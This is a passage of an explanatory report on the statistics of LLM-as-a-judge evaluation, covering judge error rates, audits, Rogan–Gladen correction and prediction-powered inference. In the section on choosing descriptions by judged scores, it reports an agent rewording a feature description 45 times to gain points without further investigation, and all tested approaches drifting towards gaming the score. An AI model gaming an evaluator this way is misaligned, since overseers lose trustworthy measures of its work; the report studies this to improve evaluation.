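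*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls comparing two models more fragile than estimating one model's accuracy, because the judge's error rates may differ between the two. This is compatible with the result for equal errors, since subtracting one model's accuracy from the other's removes any error they share. But the difference between two models is usually much smaller than either one's accuracy, so even a small unshared error can be large relative to that difference.

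Judge error can also make a feature's detection score too high. Suppose a description is too narrow, so that it truly fits 60% of the active passages and none of the inactive ones. Its true balanced accuracy is 0.80. The other active passages are likely to be near misses, because they activate the same feature, whereas most inactive passages are unrelated to it. If the judge accepts 95% of the fitting passages, 40% of the near misses and 2% of the inactive passages, it accepts 73% of the active passages, and the reported balanced accuracy is 0.855. A perfect description would score 0.965 with the same judge. The gap between the two descriptions shrinks from 0.20 to 0.11, largely because the judge accepts so many near misses.

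### An example of unequal errors

Crayton measured how much unequal errors distorted a real comparison. Crayton asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then followed up with either a neutral request to reconsider the answer or a message that put pressure on the model. An automatic scorer decided whether each reply made an unsupported claim about the invented thing, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, for ambiguous ones. The scorer gave a yes-or-no verdict on one property of one text, although the property was the same throughout.

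On a balanced sample of 288 replies, the scorer agreed with a second language model, Mistral Large 3, on 92% of them, and its F1 score was 0.916. Its false-acceptance rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the message, but each rate comes from only 20 to 38 replies, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

Better evidence comes from 300 pairings of a question with a model, 50 for each of the six models. For each pairing, Crayton compared the replies to several messages, with a third model, MiniMax M3, as an extra check. The table gives the difference in how often models made unsupported claims, in percentage points:

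| Comparison | Automatic scorer | Mistral Large 3 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing confidence in the model's knowledge, minus the neutral message | +9.3 | +2.3 | +2.3 |
| Also insisting that the thing exists and asking for a direct answer, minus the neutral message | +11.3 | +7.0 | +10.7 |
| The same insistent message, minus telling the model to assume that the thing exists | −16.3 | −16.7 | −19.0 |

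In the first row, with Mistral Large 3 as the reference, the scorer overstated the difference by 7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). The difference had looked clear, but after accounting for this error it could be zero. In the second row, the size of the overstatement depends on the reference model. The difference in the third row hardly changed, and none of the three differences changed direction.

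Both references were models, so the table shows how much models disagree with one another, not how far any of them is from human judgment. It also shows that an effect can be four times as large under one scorer as under another even when overall agreement is 92%.

### D5's judged and human differences

D5 is the best documented case in which researchers calculated the same kind of difference with a judge and with people. Its judge was a version of Flan-T5 from 2023, so the size of the gap says little about current models, but the possible causes still apply. Zhong and colleagues published V and V′ for 13 discoveries:

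| Description (shortened) | V | V′ | V′ divided by V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses coronavirus | 0.21 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| Mentions children or family | 0.08 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| Positive or uplifting language | 0.12 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| Refers to illegal immigrants as criminals | 0.09 | 0.19 | 2.1 |
| Argues for fair treatment of immigrants | 0.16 | 0.35 | 2.2 |
| Mentions lack of legroom | 0.16 | 0.38 | 2.4 |
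| References pop culture | 0.21 | 0.58 | 2.8 |
| References violence or aggression | 0.06 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| Involves physical activity | 0.13 | 0.37 | 2.8 |
| Informal tone | 0.08 | 0.24 | 3.0 |
| Mentions disasters and crimes | 0.03 | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| Business or finance keywords | 0.08 | 0.35 | 4.4 |
| Vivid imagery and metaphors | 0.09 | 0.45 | 5.0 |

V′ is larger than V in every row, with an average of 0.29 compared to 0.12. Equal judge errors can't produce this pattern, because they would make V′ smaller than V.

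One possible cause is that the judge's error rates differed between the two collections being compared. The description about business keywords came from a comparison of tweets by bots with tweets by people. If bots post a lot of advertising that isn't strictly about business or finance, a lenient judge would wrongly accept more of the bots' tweets. Zhong and colleagues didn't publish the judge's error rates for each collection, so this is only a guess.

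But unequal errors should sometimes reduce a difference, and here they never did. The way descriptions were selected could explain this. D5 kept a description only if the judge found a difference with a p-value below 0.001. Zhong and colleagues then picked 21 for people to check, partly because they expected a small sample to be enough. This favours descriptions with a large V′. A description was therefore less likely to reach the table if the judge's errors reduced its difference.

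Chance in which texts the judge read accounts for a much smaller part of the average gap of 0.18. The published p-values imply a sampling error in V′ of only about 0.02 to 0.03 for most descriptions. Selection can produce a gap as large as 0.18 only if the judge's errors already favour some descriptions over others.

The human ratings are another possible cause. V is an average of graded answers, and unsure or careless raters bring it closer to zero. If raters gave an average of 0.7 to texts that fit and 0.3 to texts that don't, V would be only 40% of the true difference. A judge that gave perfect yes-or-no verdicts would then produce a V′ 2.5 times as large as V.

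This would also explain why V′ is always larger. The ratios in the last column range from 1.3 to 5.0, but V is estimated from fewer than 200 texts per description. Given the sampling errors implied by the p-values, a constant ratio of about 2.7 is compatible with all 13 rows, so the high ratios for metaphors and business keywords may be due to chance.

But human ratings probably don't explain the whole gap. Zhong and colleagues trained the judge on averages of the same kind of ratings, so it should have learned to give cautious scores too. Carelessness would also have to be severe to explain the gap. The image raters in the study by Oikarinen and colleagues were wrong about 13% of the time, and that error rate would reduce V by only about a quarter. All three causes probably contributed, but we can't tell from the published figures how much each did.

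The real gap may be larger than the table shows, because Zhong and colleagues dropped eight of the 21 descriptions when people's ratings didn't show a clear enough difference. The remaining rows are therefore skewed towards high values of both V and V′.

The p-values published with V′ don't help detect such problems. The p-value for "involves physical activity" was about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but it tests only whether the judge's verdicts differ between the collections. Suppose a description truly fits 20% of the texts in both collections, and the judge has the unequal false-acceptance rates from the earlier example. Then V is 0 but V′ is 0.16, and with 1,000 texts per collection the p-value would be far below D5's threshold of 0.001.

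The order of the descriptions is more reliable than the size of the differences. The rank correlation mentioned earlier is 0.71, but with only 13 descriptions, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.91. Of the 70 pairs of descriptions with no tie in either measure, V and V′ put 14 in opposite orders. For instance, vivid imagery scores much higher than coronavirus on V′ but much lower on V. Some of these reversals must come from sampling error in V.

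Paulo and colleagues later found similar correlations for feature descriptions. They had people rate how well 81 descriptions matched about 700 passages, on a four-point scale from unrelated to fully describing the activity. The average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Karvonen and colleagues cite this finding to support their own use of a judge. But a correlation doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low overall. People also rated how well a description matched the passages overall, rather than counting which passages it fit. If they mostly saw passages that activated the feature, a description that was much too broad would have lost few points.

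### Choosing descriptions by their judged scores

The more descriptions a system tries, the more the winner's score is likely to overstate its quality. Suppose 60 descriptions all have a V of 0.10, and the judge's errors add a different amount to each, averaging zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest V′ of the 60 will be about 0.22 on average. These errors come from the judge, not from sampling, so judging more texts won't reduce the overstatement, and checking the winner on new texts with the same judge won't reveal it.

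Training a model on judged scores repeats this selection many times. Zhong and colleagues tried this with Flan-T5 on small problems that asked how two groups of four texts differed. For each of 30,000 problems, the model proposed and judged eight descriptions, and the researchers trained it on the one with the highest V′. On new problems, the average V′ rose from 0.22 to 0.37, but the average V, from human ratings, rose only from 0.07 to 0.10.

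V′ rose by 0.15 and V by 0.03, but V′ was already about three times as large as V before training. If that ratio had stayed the same, the improvement in V would have raised V′ to about 0.31. Only the remaining 0.06 of the increase is evidence that the model learned to write descriptions that the judge overrates, and rounding and sampling error make even that uncertain. The rise in V was statistically significant, so the training did help, but someone who saw only V′ would have greatly overestimated how much.

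An agent that can see its own scores may rewrite a description to suit the judge. Parkhamchuk and Payne built one that could run experiments on a feature and revise its description, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both agent and judge. They compared it with delphi, the standard software, which writes a description in one attempt, and with researchers who specialise in interpretability. These are the average scores for 27 features:

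| Who wrote the description | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% |

In one run, the agent reworded a description 45 times to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several ways of writing a description and kept the highest-scoring one did better than both delphi and the agent. Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that every approach they tried drifted towards gaming the score.

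They believe the experts' descriptions were better because the experts accounted for weaker activity and exceptions. One feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date". The expert's description covered all three phrases and scored 59% in detection, while delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. A judge that applied the descriptions correctly would accept any passage containing "so far" under either one. Unless "thus far" and "to date" were common in the inactive passages, the low score must come mainly from the judge's difficulty with the longer description.

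Other descriptions score low because they don't directly say what kind of text activates the feature, which is what detection tests. For one feature, the expert wrote that it anticipates a next word related to applications. This description scored 55%, while delphi's description of the surrounding text scored 85.5%, even though the expert may have understood the feature better.

The evidence that experts wrote better descriptions is limited. Parkhamchuk and Payne set the criteria for a good description themselves, and an average of 58% is low enough that some of the experts' descriptions may have been wrong or unsuitable for the test. Paulo and colleagues, however, found that on about 100 features, descriptions written by people had the same median detection score, 0.74, as those written by Llama 3.1 70B. People's descriptions may score badly only when they are long and have many qualifications.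 If so, choosing descriptions by score favours simple ones even when a more complicated one is correct.

### Rare features and uneven tests

As mentioned earlier, most of the passages that a judge accepts in ordinary text can be wrong when a feature is rare, even if the balanced accuracy is high. Suppose a judge with a given description accepts 90% of the passages that activate a feature and rejects 95% of those that don't, for a balanced accuracy of 0.925. The feature is active in one passage in 10,000, which is still more often than Paulo and colleagues say is typical of SAE features. In a million passages:

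| | Active | Inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 100 | 999,900 |
| Accepted | 90 | 49,995 |

Only 90 of the 50,085 accepted passages activate the feature, so the precision is about 0.2%. For half of the accepted passages to activate it, the judge would have to reject 99.991% of all passages that don't.

An ordinary test can't show whether a judge's false acceptances make precision very low. If a judge makes no mistakes on 100 random inactive passages, its false-acceptance rate could still be as high as 3%, and the precision would then be about 0.3%. EleutherAI also calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision, and notes that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become rarer. This matters more for using a description to search a large body of text than for comparing two descriptions on the same balanced test.

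The mix of passages in the test also affects what a score means. In Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark, the judge reads 14 passages per feature: the two with the strongest activity, two from a sample that favours strong activity, and ten random ones. The paper describes the score as the accuracy of the judge's predictions and mentions no correction for the uneven numbers. If the score is plain accuracy, and none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge that always answers no is right on 10 of 14 passages, or 71%.

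| Judge's verdicts | Active passages accepted (of 4) | Random passages rejected (of 10) | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 0 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Description too narrow | 2 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Description too broad | 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

A judge that rejects every description would therefore score only slightly below 0.75 on this test, whereas 0.75 on a balanced test is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

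Plain accuracy also favours strict judges here. Suppose two judges, each with a Youden's index of 0.7, score a perfect description. One accepts 70% of the active passages and rejects all the random ones, and the other accepts all the active passages and rejects 70% of the random ones. The description gets an accuracy of 0.91 from the strict judge and 0.79 from the lenient one, although its balanced accuracy would be 0.85 with either. A researcher who switched from one judge to the other might mistake the change for a real difference between SAEs.

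Karvonen and colleagues note that judged scores have often shown no statistically significant differences between SAE designs. Judge error probably isn't the main reason. If the judge has a Youden's index of 0.8 and the same error rates for both designs, the measured difference is only a fifth smaller than the true one, and noise from the choice of text and passages has a far larger effect.

### Can judge error reverse a comparison?

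If a judge is better than guessing and has the same error rates for both options, its errors can't reverse a comparison except by chance. Unequal error rates can reverse it when they favour the option with the lower true rate by more than the true difference. When a description is rare, a small difference in error rates is enough. In the earlier example, a complaint appears in 2% of one airline's reviews and 1% of another's. If the judge's false-acceptance rate were 7% for the second airline instead of 5%, that airline's reported share would rise from 5.85% to 7.8%. The complaint would then look more common there than at the first airline, whose reported share is 6.7%.

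When comparing descriptions, the judge may find one harder to apply than the other, as with "so far". Suppose its error rates don't depend on whether the feature is active, but its Youden's index is J₁ for the better description and J₂ for the worse one. If the true balanced accuracies are B₁ and B₂, the order reverses when

J₁ / J₂ < (B₂ − 0.5) / (B₁ − 0.5)

If the true accuracies are 0.95 and 0.85, the right-hand side is 0.78, so the worse description scores higher when the judge's index is more than 22% lower for the better one. For example, if the index is 0.6 for the better, more complicated description and 0.9 for the worse, simpler one, the better description scores 0.77 and the worse one 0.815.

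The easiest way to look for such effects is to change the judge and keep everything else the same. Paulo and colleagues did this with three judges. In a separate comparison, they changed who wrote the descriptions. The table gives median scores:

| What changed | Model or person | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
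| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Writer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Writer | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Writer | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Writer | Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Replacing the 70B model with the 8B one lowered fuzzing scores by 0.06, detection scores by 0.04 and simulation scores by 0.03, whether the model was writing the descriptions or judging them. Someone who saw only the lower scores couldn't tell whether the descriptions or the judge had got worse.

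If the smaller judge's extra errors were equal for active and inactive passages, the formula would give it a Youden's index about 77% of the larger judge's in fuzzing and 83% in detection. These estimates are rough because they use medians.

In the fuzzing runs that Chen examined, the reported accuracy also varied with the judge. On the same 500 features, the average balanced accuracy was 0.864 with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge and 0.812 with Llama 3.1 70B. On another 50 features, it was 0.858 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, 0.841 with the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.790 with Llama 3.1 70B. The runs date from different months, so the judges may not have been given identical items.

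Changing the judge moved the scores by about 0.05 in several cases. In Paulo and colleagues' results, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 for SAEs with 131,000 features and 0.73 for SAEs with 16,000. That 0.03 difference could disappear or reverse if one team used Gemini and another used Llama. Ordinary neurons scored much lower, with a median of 0.62 for the 32 most active neurons on each token, so a change of judge is unlikely to reverse the comparison between them and SAE features.

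Using one judge for everything avoids this problem, but that judge may still handle some methods' descriptions better than others'. To check for that, researchers would need to rank the same methods with several judges and with people, which none of these studies did. Paulo and colleagues' medians for the three judges don't show whether individual descriptions changed rank. They did find that simulation scores agreed better with other scores when Claude was the simulation judge. On 100 features, the rank correlation between simulation and fuzzing was 0.75 with Claude and 0.69 with Llama 3.1 70B. This suggests that weaker judges add some noise to the ranking of features as well as lowering their scores.

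Two judges could produce the same ranking and both be wrong. Crayton had Claude Sonnet 5 score the same 288 replies as the automatic scorer. Claude agreed with Mistral Large 3 on 95% of them, compared with 92% for the first scorer. But both scorers were less reliable at identifying unsupported claims after a message that allowed the model to treat the invented thing as real than after the neutral message. Mistral Large 3 confirmed all 23 of Claude's positive verdicts after the neutral message and 16 of 19 after the other. For the first scorer, it confirmed 23 of 24 and 15 of 18. These counts are too small to establish that the two scorers share an error, but if they do, replacing the first scorer with Claude wouldn't have revealed it.

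## How can a judge be checked and its results corrected?

In an audit, researchers compare a judge's verdicts with people's verdicts on a sample of the texts it judged. This shows how often the judge errs, and if the researchers draw the sample properly, they can also use the comparison to correct the judge's totals.

### A worked audit

In this invented example, an analyst has 5,000 reviews of airline A and 5,000 of airline B, and a judge has checked each one for "mentions lack of legroom". The judge accepted 2,000 of A's reviews (40%) and 1,000 of B's (20%), which is 30% overall. V′ is therefore 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20.

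For each airline, the analyst draws 100 random reviews that the judge accepted and 100 that it rejected. Labelling only the accepted reviews would reveal false acceptances but not reviews that the judge wrongly rejected. Three people label each review. The analyst uses the majority answer but keeps all three labels to check whether the judge's errors occur on reviews that people also disagree about.

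Raters who check a judge should not see its verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue. The labelling form showed raters the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls their labels towards it.

| | Judge accepted | Fit, of 100 labelled | Judge rejected | Fit, of 100 labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
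| Airline A | 2,000 | 54 | 3,000 | 2 |
| Airline B | 1,000 | 71 | 4,000 | 1 |

Each labelled review stands for many others. An accepted review of A stands for 20 reviews and a rejected one for 30, while for B the numbers are 10 and 40. Scaling up gives the estimates for the whole collections:

| | Fit, accepted | Fit, rejected | Don't fit, accepted | Don't fit, rejected | Share that fits | Sensitivity | Specificity |
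|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline A | 1,080 | 60 | 920 | 2,940 | 22.8% | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Airline B | 710 | 40 | 290 | 3,960 | 15.0% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Both | 1,790 | 100 | 1,210 | 6,900 | 18.9% | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Without the weights, the same 400 labels would give a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.72, because accepted reviews make up half of the sample but only 30% of the collections.

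The 95% interval for specificity is about 0.72 to 0.80 for A and 0.91 to 0.95 for B, so the judge does make more false acceptances on A. Sensitivity is much less certain because it depends on three missed reviews. It could be from about 0.86 to 0.98 over both airlines, and the sample is too small to show whether it differs between A and B.

The weighted labels also give V directly as about 0.08, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.13, so the judge's estimate was more than double the true difference.

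To find out why specificity is lower for A, the analyst adds 50 hard negatives, which are reviews that complain about the seat but not about legroom. If the judge accepts 20 of them, its false-acceptance rate on such reviews is 40% (interval 28 to 54%). The analyst leaves these 50 out of the table because they were picked for their difficulty and would make the judge look worse than it is on the whole collection.

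Few projects can collect 400 labels for every description. One alternative is to draw 20 descriptions at random and label 20 texts for each. But a judge that misapplies a description will get many of that description's texts wrong, so these 400 labels carry less information than 400 independent ones. The standard survey formula accounts for this by dividing the number of labels by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of texts per description and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same description. If ρ is 0.1, the 400 labels carry as much information as about 138 independent ones.

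Confidence intervals should reflect that a judge's errors can cluster by description. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single pairs. An audit can resample whole descriptions in the same way. Twenty texts are enough to show that the judge fails badly on a description, but not to distinguish a specificity of 0.76 from one of 0.93.

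### How many labels does an audit need?

To estimate a rate p to within ±w with 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / w²

Sensitivity needs n texts that fit, and specificity needs n that don't. If the description is rare, finding enough texts that fit takes most of the work:

| Margin | Fitting texts, if sensitivity is 0.95 | Non-fitting texts, if specificity is 0.85 | Random texts to label if 19% fit | Random texts to label if 2% fit |
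|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 73 | 196 | 380 | 3,650 |
| ±3 points | 203 | 544 | 1,070 | 10,150 |
| ±2 points | 456 | 1,225 | 2,400 | 22,800 |

The last two columns give the number of random texts that people would have to label to find the fitting ones. Drawing texts by the judge's verdict lets people label fewer, because fitting texts are more common among those the judge accepts. It also makes the estimated share more precise. In the worked audit, the overall share of 18.9% has a margin of ±2.4 points, compared with ±3.8 for a random sample of 400 reviews drawn without the judge.

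A similar idea works for features. In a study of vision networks, Oikarinen and colleagues used a model to choose the most informative images to show raters, which cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. Researchers using any such method have to record each item's chance of selection so that they can weight it properly afterwards.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Sometimes the labels come from an earlier audit and only the judge's verdicts are available for the new texts. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this situation in 1978, for medical screening tests. It takes the earlier formula for the share of texts that a judge accepts, (1 − specificity) + Youden's index × true rate, and solves it for the true rate:

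true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / Youden's index

For an observed rate of 0.30, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, the corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1), or 0.1875.

The same formula can correct a detection score. In the earlier example with this judge, it recovers the true balanced accuracy of 0.95 from the reported 0.86. But near misses are usually more common among active passages, so researchers should measure the judge's specificity separately for active and inactive passages.

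Dividing by Youden's index also magnifies any error in the estimated rates. The next table assumes a true rate of 20%, equal sensitivity and specificity, 100 labelled texts that fit and 100 that don't, and enough judged texts to make the observed rate practically exact. The margins come from the variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Youden's index | Margin of the corrected rate (95%) |
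|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | ±4 points |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | ±6 points |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | ±11 points |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | ±19 points |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | ±40 points |

If people labelled 200 random texts without using the judge, the margin would be about ±5.5 points. Only the best judge in the table gives a smaller margin. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives a condition for the corrected estimate to be more precise than human labels alone. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, its formula implies that Youden's index must be above about 0.71, however common the property is. None of the seven judges tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers met the paper's condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

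Labeling the right mix of fitting and non-fitting texts also helps. The paper suggests labeling a small pilot set, for example ten texts of each kind, and then calculating how to divide the remaining labels. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 that accepts 30% of texts, the paper's formula gives a ratio of about four non-fitting texts to every fitting one.

The correction can also produce an impossible negative rate if the judge accepts a smaller share of texts than its estimated false-acceptance rate. This happened in the catalogue study, where the specificity for one dataset was estimated from three labels and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations with an AI agent, although human reviewers confirmed 23. No formula can recover the true rate when the judge flags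 nothing. *Catching One in Five* also warns against mixing units, such as using a sensitivity measured on single sentences to correct a rate measured on whole reviews.

### Why old error rates may not apply

The Rogan–Gladen correction works on a new collection with a different base rate if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. These rates often change, because they depend on how many near misses the collection contains. They also depend on the description. A judge may almost never wrongly accept "mentions a refund" but often wrongly accept "mentions lack of legroom", so error rates measured for one description can't be used to correct results for the other.

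In the worked audit, correcting with pooled rates makes the comparison between the airlines less accurate. The pooled rates of 0.95 and 0.85 give corrected shares of 31% for airline A and 6% for airline B. The difference grows from 20 to 25 percentage points, while the audit's own estimate is 8 points. The combined total is almost right, so checking only the total would not reveal the problem.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found a case where a shared correction made a wrong answer worse. Mistral Large judged whether two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered biology exam questions correctly. Its Youden's index was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Gemma's true accuracy was higher by 0.048, but most of the estimates pointed the other way:

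| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate labels (explained below) | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

This case is extreme because a judge with an index of 0.09 is hardly better than guessing. But the shared correction also failed on mathematics questions, where the intervals for the difference in Youden's index included zero. The two models' true accuracies there were almost identical, but the shared correction put them 0.089 apart.

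Separate error rates avoid this bias but can leave too little data. Crayton corrected the results separately for replies that followed the confident message and replies that followed the neutral one. The interval for the difference then included zero, so the corrected results could not show that the confident message had any effect.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average over all texts and adds the average gap between people and the judge on a random labelled subset. If the judge's average is 0.30 on everything, and on the subset people give 0.19 and the judge 0.31, the estimate is

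0.30 + (0.19 − 0.31) = 0.18

This also works for graded ratings such as D5's T. To estimate V, researchers can apply it to each collection separately and subtract.

A weak judge can make the PPI estimate less precise than the human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, therefore adds a weight, λ:

estimate = people's average on the subset + λ × (judge's average on everything − judge's average on the subset)

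Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, the best λ here is about 0.58, and the estimate becomes 0.184.

As the judge gets worse, λ approaches 0 and the PPI++ estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone. With 200 random labels and a true rate of 20%, its margin of error is about ±3 points if Youden's index is 0.9, ±5 if it is 0.6 and ±5.5 if it is 0.2. The Rogan–Gladen margin at 0.2 was ±40 points.

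Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with a large random labelled sample, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than guessing. For yes-or-no verdicts, no method can be more precise than PPI++ with the best λ without making further assumptions. They also tested the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4's answers and those of three other models, using 10% of each dataset as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++.

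Even the PPI++ intervals are not much better than those from the human labels alone. The ordinary formula, applied to the 41 to 49 human labels in each sample, gives intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges' verdicts added little information because their Youden's indexes were only 0.14 to 0.46.

PPI and Rogan–Gladen fail in different circumstances. PPI needs the labelled texts to be a random sample of the texts in question. Suppose the analyst reuses an old labelled set in which half the reviews fit. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 would accept 55% of that set, which is 0.05 too high, so PPI would subtract 0.05 from the observed 0.30 and give 0.25. Rogan–Gladen would still give the correct 0.1875. But if the new collection has more near misses than the old set, both methods will be wrong. PPI++ is the better choice if the analyst can label a random sample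 of the new collection. Rogan–Gladen is mainly useful when new labels are impossible to get and there is good reason to believe the old error rates still hold.

The ordinary formula requires random selection, so an analyst can't use it after labelling only the suspicious-looking verdicts, or after stopping as soon as the result looks good. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on PPI for evaluating AI assumes that earlier results don't influence which items people label next. Newer versions relax this assumption. Another extension, in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), trains a classifier to predict where people and the judge will agree, so that the judge can be used on the comparisons where it helps. Its judge, GPT-5.2, matched people's preferences between chatbot answers only 68% of the time.

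### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that the best possible saving depends on the correlation r between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited judge verdicts, each random human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − r²)

labels used without a judge. For yes-or-no verdicts, r depends on the base rate as well as on the judge. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 makes each label worth about 3.7 if 20% of texts fit, but only 1.3 if 2% do. So a judge saves few labels in estimating how common a rare complaint is, even if it rarely makes a mistake.

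Their best-known result is that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, it can at most halve the number of labels needed. In their experiments, reductions of more than half were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit applies to judges that mark another model's answers, and it does not carry over directly to judging whether a description fits an example. A judge may find it easy to recognise a complaint about legroom, for instance, in which case the reduction can be larger.

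Dorner and colleagues also showed that a high agreement rate does not guarantee a small bias. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of texts, its estimate of the share that fit a description can be off by up to five percentage points in either direction, and a comparison between two groups can be off by up to ten. In the worked audit, the judge agrees with the weighted human labels on 87% of reviews, so the largest possible error is 13 points. The actual error is 11 points because nearly all of the judge's mistakes are false acceptances.

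### Which changes make a judge better?

Running the old and new judges on the same labelled pairs tests whether a change helps. If a new prompt corrects 30 verdicts but gets 12 wrong that were previously right, the net gain is 18. McNemar's test, which uses only the 42 changed verdicts, gives a p-value below 0.01. Accuracy should be measured on pairs that were not used to choose the prompt, because the best of ten prompts will have scored well partly by luck.

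Asking the same model several times and taking a majority vote reduces only random error. If three verdicts are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if a misunderstanding makes all three wrong on the same 8% of texts, the majority will be wrong on at least those texts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a test in which 8% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts flipped when its output was allowed to vary randomly. Repeating a prompt can help only with unstable verdicts like these.

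Using several prompts can average out errors specific to one wording, and using several models can average out errors specific to one model. Neither removes errors that all the prompts or models share. For example, a majority vote of the 14 models that judged feedback on students' programs still accepted about four-fifths of the invalid feedback. Judging two texts in both orders, however, cancels a consistent preference for one position.

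Some methods try to subtract a known bias, such as a preference for longer texts. This can make the results worse if people have the same preference for good reasons. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested this on picking the two best of seven answers, where the reference ranking favoured detail. The correction lowered the share of top answers the judge found from 0.58 to 0.52. Similarly, a long review has more room to mention legroom, so a judge that accepts more long reviews may be right.

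Training a judge on human labels can reduce shared bias by correcting the model where its judgments differ from people's, but it can also teach the model the raters' mistakes. Zhong and colleagues improved their 2022 judge by training it on 302 descriptions, each with 30 pairs of texts. They then averaged its parameters with the original model's to help it perform better on unfamiliar texts. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that specially trained judges can outperform larger general models, but ask how well they perform on new questions and on the output of newer models. A trained judge therefore needs testing on descriptions that were not in its training data.

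A stronger model can reduce both kinds of error, but researchers should check this for each task. In three comparisons by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had a higher Youden's index than GPT-4o mini in one (0.46 against 0.31), a lower one in another (0.14 against 0.43) and the same in the third. Each figure is based on fewer than 50 labels, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the results do not support the idea that the newer model is always the better judge.

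Clearer descriptions can remove errors that every judge would make. For instance, the analyst might replace "mentions lack of legroom" with "states or clearly implies that the passenger had too little room for their legs". The example of the passenger who sat sideways to Vancouver would then fit. The analyst would also need new human labels, because the old ones apply to the original description. Published before-and-after figures for such rewrites are hard to find.

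Code can remove both random error and bias when checking for surface properties such as hyperlinks. The 2022 judge detected hyperlinks less reliably than a simple rule did. A rule still needs a quick check against human labels, because a search for "http" will miss an address written as "example dot com".

If people review the judge's low-confidence verdicts, the audit should sample from the final labels, because the results depend on them. This includes labels that people changed.

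### What to report about a judge

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and Youden's index with intervals, along with the difference in Youden's index between the groups being compared. If the index is low or differs a lot between groups, it advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most welcome answer. For feature scores, van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check and a minimum reporting checklist.

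For judges of descriptions, a useful report would state:

- the exact model and version, the full prompt, the number of texts per prompt and how the program handled unreadable answers
- how the researchers drew the labelled pairs, how many there were of each kind, and the results on hard negatives
- who labelled the pairs, how many people labelled each one, how often they agreed and whether they saw the judge's verdict
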